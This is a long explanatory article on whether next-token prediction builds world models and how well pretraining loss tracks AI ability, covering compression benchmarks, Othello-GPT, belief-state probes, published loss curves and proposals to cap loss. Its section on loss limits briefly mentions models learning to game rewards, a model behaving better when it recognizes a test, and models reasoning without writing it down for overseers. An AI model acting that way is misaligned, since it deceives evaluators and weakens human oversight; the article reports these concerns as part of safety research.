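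Compression contests show what finite learners can do. The Large Text Compression Benchmark has ranked programs for more than 20 years by how small they can make a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The score includes the size of the decompression program and any network weights it needs, because otherwise the program could contain the file itself. This rule penalizes large models heavily. Greene found that Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, encoded recent news at 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the standard compressor gzip. But its weights take up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that it would have to compress about 2.88 billion bytes of news to beat zstd, another standard compressor, when the weights are counted.

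Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, trained the network during compression so that the file does not have to contain the trained weights. The compressor and the decompressor start with identical networks and train them in the same way after each piece of text, so their weights continue to match. The entry stores 4.33 MB of starting weights, copies them into a network of 163 million parameters, and reduces the billion bytes to 105.39 MB, or about 0.84 bits per byte. In September 2026 this put it second on the benchmark and first among entries that use only a neural network for prediction. The score shows that the network captured much of the structure of Wikipedia, but not that it can do anything else. Tommy He calls compression of one file a limited measure of intelligence.

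Delétang and colleagues found that a model can compress one kind of data well and others badly. They trained a small network of 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.0% of its original size, not counting the network's weights, but expanded pieces of photographs to 215.8% and recorded speech to 228.2%. On the photographs it used more than 17 bits for each 8-bit byte, which corresponds to giving the correct value a probability of roughly 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 256 for a blind guess.

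By contrast, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed the photographs to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures also leave out the weights. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have learned the patterns in each image or recording from the part it had already processed. It differs from the small network in both size and training data, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of the two made it more general. The results do suggest that the argument for prediction depends on having a large model and varied data, because a low loss on one source was not enough.

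### What predicting text requires

Unlike photographs and sound, which record the world directly, text is written by people about the world. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that this difference matters less than it seems. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it.

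Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that led to it. He reasoned that if a network understands people that well, someone could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Such a person might not exist, but he thought the network could probably extrapolate. He did not claim that prediction alone would amount to AGI, and he expected the approach that succeeded it to combine many earlier ideas.

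Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues that a predictor may need more ability than the writers it predicts. Suppose a web page contains the line "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer could simply multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor that has read only "8633 =" has to find the factors, which for large numbers is far harder than multiplication. A scientist writes a results section after running the experiment, but the predictor has to anticipate what the experiment found. Predicting a person's mistake also takes more knowledge than making it, because the predictor needs to know which wrong answers are likely and something about the person. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing in the task limits a predictor to human intelligence.

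That conclusion is sound, but it concerns the best possible score, and a network may score far worse. One reply to Yudkowsky imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. A player must break the encryption to play perfectly, but can win a third of the games without breaking it. Gradient descent also gives little weight to the hard cases, because lines with large prime factors are too rare to affect the average loss much.

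A network may predict well by working out the answer to a problem and then predicting that a competent writer will state it. Or it may reproduce the steps that people write down when they solve such problems, and reach the answer because the steps are valid. The second approach depends more on what people already know how to do, although the network could still combine their methods in new ways.

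Some text does train a predictor to do better than its writers. If a chess record names the winner before it lists the moves, a predictor learns which moves go with winning. Someone can then ask for the moves of a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might play better than anyone in the records. This depends on extrapolation, which Sutskever also relied on but later became less optimistic about. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Reinforcement learning, as well as prediction, helped produce GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games ten months later.

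### Othello-GPT

Researchers can test Sutskever's claim about what forms inside a network when they know exactly what process produced the data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move has to trap a row of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The model started from random weights and received no information about the rules, the discs or which squares lie next to each other.

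After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed all games that began with one of the four possible openings from the training data, about a quarter of the total, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

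To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to infer from the network's internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%. Probes on an untrained copy of the network had an error rate of about 26%, so most of the information about the board came from the network's training.

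A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations partway through a calculation until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those boards are not in any training game, so this is good evidence that the network was using its internal board to predict moves.

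The probes in this experiment had to be nonlinear because no simple weighted sum of activations gave the color of a disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this was because Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which switches every turn. With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could flip a disc by adding a vector to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per position.

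They also found that the internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be good enough. Altering the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

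In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same games and found that the result held for other architectures. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, which revealed some weaknesses that did not show up in one-step prediction.

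Othello is also an unusually favorable case. When the moves are random, a model can learn only which ones are legal, and the board completely determines that. The training set was also very large for such a small world. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues instead trained a model on a much smaller set of about 140,000 tournament games, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Ordinary text depends on far more than the state of 64 squares, and it has no equivalent of a list of moves from which a reader could reconstruct its whole background.

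### Belief states

In most situations the past leaves the state of the world uncertain, and a good predictor has to keep track of the possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what this requires in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One of their examples is a process that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1, and then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 can tell that a random digit comes next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, there are two equally probable explanations. Either the 0 was the random digit and the next digit is 0, or the 0 started the cycle and the next digit is 1.

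The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after it is not. In the first case it is certain to be 0, and in the second it is 1 with a probability of 3/4. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next digit would lose this difference and predict badly one step later. What the observer needs is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state of the process. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after symbol x the new one is

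η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update applies Bayes' rule one symbol at a time.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use the whole sequence so far at each step, so it was not obvious that it would carry belief states in its activations. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the ideal observer's belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the linear map recovered it from the activations. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, so the fitting procedure had not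 created it.

A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. A network that kept only that forecast would represent those states identically. But the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the differences between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). Training on the next symbol alone had led the network to retain information about later symbols, as one would expect from Sutskever's argument.

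The experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a network's activations, so a language model would have to leave out much of it, and Shai and colleagues do not know which parts would remain. They also did not test whether the networks use the belief states to update their predictions, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues had done for the Othello board by editing the network's representation of it. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states in this linear form. Reaching minimum loss therefore did not require the trained network to organize its knowledge as it did.

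## How well pretraining loss has tracked the abilities of language models

Experiments on small networks show that prediction can produce an internal model, but they don't show how much ability a large language model gains when its loss falls. AI companies have figures that would help answer this but rarely publish them. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released several years of loss measurements. Loss and ability both improved over those years, but often at different times.

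The measurements describe base models, which are language models that have gone through pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction, but not yet through post-training.

### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, and he published OpenAI's record to support the proposal.

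OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. It publishes the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy, in nats per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. If both models split the code into the same tokens, the last model could compress it to a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could.

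The improvement of ten percentage points from the first ChatGPT to a system that solves open problems in mathematics probably comes mostly from tokens whose prediction depends on understanding what the program does. It may seem small because code is also full of tokens that even a weak model predicts easily, such as closing brackets, and of arbitrary choices that no model can predict. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about one half.

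Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary tests for several reasons, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Perplexity summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common loss limits and stay within them until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

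Developers can also forecast loss. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code shortly after training began. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is the amount of compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The prediction was very accurate. The formula does not reveal what a model with a given loss will be able to do, however. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

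### The break in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model from November, which reached 0.732.

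The formula from the GPT-4 report makes such a break surprising. Suppose a model's loss is 0.30 above the minimum c, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining gap. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the second by 0.067 and the third by 0.044. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss therefore falls more and more slowly. For the fall to speed up, OpenAI must have improved its data or methods, or raised its compute abruptly.

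gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simple explanation that combines these. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. The timing fits, because OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. It also fits the flat stretch before the break. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If this explanation is right, the steep fall is partly a one-time recovery, and extending the line into 2027 would be a mistake.

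Anthropic's record gives the explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. 机器之心 lists losses of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss fell by an average of about 0.0021 a month between the first two models and 0.0036 a month between the last two. That is 1.7 times as fast, compared with four to ten times for OpenAI. A cause that affected the whole industry, such as AI systems speeding up research, should have accelerated the fall by more similar amounts at both companies.

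It is harder to explain why measures of ability show no break at the same time. METR finds no change of trend in early 2026 in its own index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Neither loss nor an index has a natural unit, so a steady rise in an index does not strictly contradict an accelerating fall in loss. Still, one would expect a sevenfold change to show up in some measure of ability.

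Models' abilities had begun improving faster earlier, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the ECI of the best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's models alone caused the change, and Anthropic's began improving faster by a similar factor about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit for those three used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

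### Different abilities at the same loss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used OpenAI's figures to argue that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He compares the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives these values:

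| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not on the same scale, so they can only be compared within one company. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in ability. This 22-point gap is larger than the 16.4 points between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November. The three Claude models differ by 10.5 points in ability but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower in ability.

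In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A good base model can do a certain amount after ordinary post-training, and reinforcement learning can add much more.

Loss tracks scores in the table more closely if one compares only models with similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for seven Claude models of 2026, from Fable 5 at 0.250 and 169.9 points to the November internal model at 0.225 and 186.3 points. The correlation is about −0.95. However, seven models is a small sample, and both measures improved over time, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. An internal model from August also had a lower loss than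 Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

Kaplan also considers loss a much better indicator than training compute, which several American laws use to decide what models to regulate. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because better algorithms have contributed more than additional compute.

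### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

Pairs of models can show that post-training matters but not how much it usually adds. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this in November 2026 from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model and fitted the equation

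ECI score = α + β × log-perplexity + γ × release date

The estimate of γ, the yearly gain in ability at a fixed pretraining loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier (interval 35% to 75%), which leaves roughly half of the frontier's progress to be explained by better base models.

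In this equation, loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), but this figure does not show how much loss would account for alone. The date also stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months without lowering the loss, including the compute that models use to answer a question. The 19 models come from a limited number of developers. When Ivanov restricted the sample to one developer, the estimate could change more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

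GPT-4o and o3 came out about a year apart, so OpenAI's gain at equal loss was roughly three times Ivanov's estimate, though the two figures use slightly different versions of the index. Ivanov's estimate is probably lower because it is based only on reasoning models, so it measures how fast they improved at equal loss but excludes the jump that came from introducing them.

The estimate implies that Pachocki's proposed cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not know whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. A cap would also change the conditions under which the figure holds, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else.

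### Whether two losses are comparable

All of these comparisons assume that a lower figure means better prediction, which is true only if the measurements match.

The figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that models with different vocabularies will have very different losses even if they are equally capable. Suppose two models compress a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total cross-entropy of 240 nats. If one tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, the loss is 0.80 nats per token. If the other splits it into 250 longer tokens, the loss is 0.96. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.24 nats per byte for both models. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers in a similar way.

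OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token, so the switch could have hidden some improvement during the flat years. The switch would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

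The choice of test data also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that newer models train on more of it. Such training can make a model better at predicting code without improving it at anything else. Ivanov tested the objection on the open models with three collections of data, containing code, web text and miscellaneous material. The models' perplexities on the three collections correlated strongly, and the main estimate barely changed. Perplexities on individual data sets within each collection correlated less consistently, so one company's private code is a riskier measure than a broad mix. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

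Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, investigated whether better training data or better model designs had contributed more to progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025. They did not use loss, because loss on a fixed test set would favor whichever training data resembled it most. Instead, they trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and designs and scored them on ten benchmarks. Better data were worth as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If a similar result holds for large models, most improvements in pretraining come from changes to the training data, which make losses hard to compare. Patel and Han caution that it may not hold, because large models have enough capacity to cope with poorly filtered data.

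Testing on private code largely avoids contamination, in which test material gets into the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes why OpenAI relied on its internal code for GPT-4.5. Models trained on much of the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants of them, so a higher score may reflect memorization. However, nobody else can repeat a measurement made on private data. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Ivanov instead collected text published after every model's training data ended. Anyone can do this, but each generation of models requires new text.

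Finally, a model can have a terrible loss for a trivial reason. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model may be arbitrarily capable, but its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test data, because it gave the Z a probability of zero. A milder version is enough to distort a comparison. If a model assigns a probability of one in a billion to every token containing a Z, each such token adds 20.7 nats to the total loss. If they make up one token in a thousand, the average loss rises by about 0.02 nats, which cancels roughly a year of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

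### Loss as a limit

The letter Z would matter little to a developer who wants a low loss, but a legal or voluntary limit would give developers a reason to want a high loss. Kaplan finds three drawbacks in using loss for this purpose, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

The limit would overlook reinforcement learning. Applied to OpenAI's past models, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

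A limit based on pretraining loss would also be easy to evade. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could reduce it less. They could also train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the training data diverge from that of the test data. These choices need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on a broad test of ability, by contrast, a company has to sell a worse product or lie about the result. Developers could evade a loss limit without intending to cheat, because the limit would change which of several reasonable choices suits them best.

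The last drawback of limiting pretraining is that it would push companies toward smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue high scores or misbehave. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training together as evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. The score for misaligned behavior fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so part of the improvement could be because it behaved better when it recognized a test.

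Pachocki's limit addresses a different danger, which is that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for human overseers to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects AI monitors to improve along with the base models. He would keep loss as an early warning and also measure models' abilities after post-training, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

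### What a base model's loss measures

In a December 5 note summarised by Techkoll, METR researchers suggested that loss and ability changed pace at different times partly because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This skill can improve while the base model's loss hardly moves, according to the note. On ability indexes, a model can write as much as it needs before it answers, whereas log-perplexity measures how well it predicts each token in a fixed text. Pachocki states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower log-perplexity, overfeed.news reports.

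Under METR's hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by learning to use long reasoning, which raised their scores without improving their predictions. The base models improved quickly in 2026, but the indexes would still have risen at their old pace if the gains from longer reasoning had slowed. METR published the hypothesis in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits well with OpenAI's finding that, as loss fell, the models could complete more tasks without any written reasoning. A direct test would score each generation with a fixed, small number of output tokens. If METR is right, those scores should show a break in the trend, which the ordinary indexes do not show.

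Pretraining loss measures what the base model can predict without writing out intermediate reasoning. It doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, how well the model uses a long chain of reasoning, or what the surrounding software contributes. Similarly, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting the model access it, and the harness as letting the model apply it.

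This makes loss more useful for choosing a base model than for choosing a finished system. Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3 does not contradict this, because their post-training was very different. A fairer test would give the same post-training to base models with different losses. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come close to meeting that condition, since they entered post-training together. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and the higher score on Anthropic's index (179.4 against 177.4). Pachocki would expect this result, but it comes from a single pair, and the two-point difference is small compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

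## Models that predict equally well but represent the world differently

Two models with the same loss on a dataset predict it equally well, but they may work in entirely different ways. Suppose a model has to learn how far a stone falls from three observations: 5 meters after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three. One model is a lookup table that stores the three pairs and, for any other time, returns the distance stored for the nearest time. Another is the rule d = 5t², where d is the distance in meters and t is the time in seconds. Both have zero loss on these observations, but for a fall of four seconds the table predicts 45 meters and the rule predicts 80.

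Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. A held-out measurement at four seconds would distinguish the table from the rule, but another at two seconds would not.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z from 0 to 96 such that yz leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. The network solved 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". For most of the run, it was impossible to tell from accuracy on the training problems whether the network had learned how to divide.

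In that case held-out accuracy exposed the problem at once. It is harder to detect when a model also does well on held-out data.

### A map of Manhattan from taxi directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether a network that learns to predict directions also learns the street map. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and generated routes based on real taxi rides. Each route was written as an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "east" or "north". One training set held 2.9 million shortest routes, another held 31 million routes that were shortest after a random change to the street lengths, and a third held 91 million random walks. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next direction.

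The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Testing whether a model predicts legal next moves can be misleading, however. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards, because the only illegal move is into a full column. If the players choose at random, 1/7 is also the correct probability on all those boards, so cross-entropy would hardly penalize the program either. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model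 must have recovered the rules of its world if its set of possible next tokens is right in every situation, but a model that is right in 99% of situations may have recovered almost nothing.

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the compression score measures how often a model treats them alike. Two routes that reach different intersections should allow different continuations, and distinction recall measures what share of the true differences the model reproduces. A perfect model scores 1 on both. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's directions with randomly chosen legal ones that still left a way to the destination.

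| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest after changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

When detours made up only 1% of turns, the first model's share of valid routes fell to 69%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours.

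Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. The reconstructed map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added errors to routes from the true map at the model's error rate, the resulting reconstruction was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors did not explain the model's distorted map.

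Some of these failures follow from the training data. A model trained only on shortest routes should assign legal but wasteful turns a probability near zero, because they never occur in its data. Even if its predictions were perfect, it would have low distinction recall and no training on detours. The low compression score is harder to explain this way, because the shortest route from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi got there.

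*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) directly challenges the evidence for the strange map. It examined the activations of the random-walk model and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. Targeted changes to the activations showed that the model uses this map to navigate. The paper points out that a reconstruction from outputs cannot distinguish an incoherent map from a fault in the mechanisms that locate the model on the map and guide it. These findings are consistent with the model's near-perfect handling of moderate detours.

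The Manhattan results therefore best support the conclusion that more varied training data helps a model learn a more accurate map. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on the compression and distinction tests and continued to do well under forced detours, while a model trained on championship games failed as soon as detours began. Changing the objective may also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state produced a more accurate map from the same random walks.

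### The inductive bias probe

People often adapt large models to new tasks with a small number of examples, and a model that has learned how a system works should need fewer of them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
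2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a training set of 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model on this set and record the labels it predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original pretrained model each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

No single prediction counts as wrong, because the label of an unseen state is arbitrary. The probe instead measures how the model groups inputs when it generalizes:

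R-IB = P( same prediction | same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( same prediction | different states )

R-IB is the bias toward respecting states and D-IB the bias toward distinguishing them. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gave every input the same label would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so both measures are necessary.

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which can be used to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, which also applies to falling objects and tides. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000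 of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

They then ran a version of the probe for continuous quantities. The state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were linear functions of that state. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the transformer's predictions for about 10,000 simulated systems. Each sample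 produced a different formula. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A simple nearest-neighbor method that had access to the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including noise. The odd formulas are therefore good evidence that the transformer did not use Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it used five other laws.

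The probe gave more mixed results for Othello. The pretrained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet the transformer's scores (R-IB 0.70, D-IB 0.62) were no better than those of an untrained copy (0.71 and 0.84). The transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Pretraining had rewarded the network only for predicting moves, and many boards allow the same moves.

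Pretraining still helped with other questions about the board. For example, when the transformer had to judge which color had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network must therefore have learned a good deal about the discs, even if it did not use whole boards as units when the labels were arbitrary.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned Newton's law and whether small changes could fix this. They added three inductive biases, none of which contained the law.

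The first was spatial smoothness. The original transformer had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random starting vector, so at the start of training, neighboring positions were no more related than distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A network cannot work out distances without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues found that fewer bins helped, but they used continuous coordinates and squared error in their main experiments.

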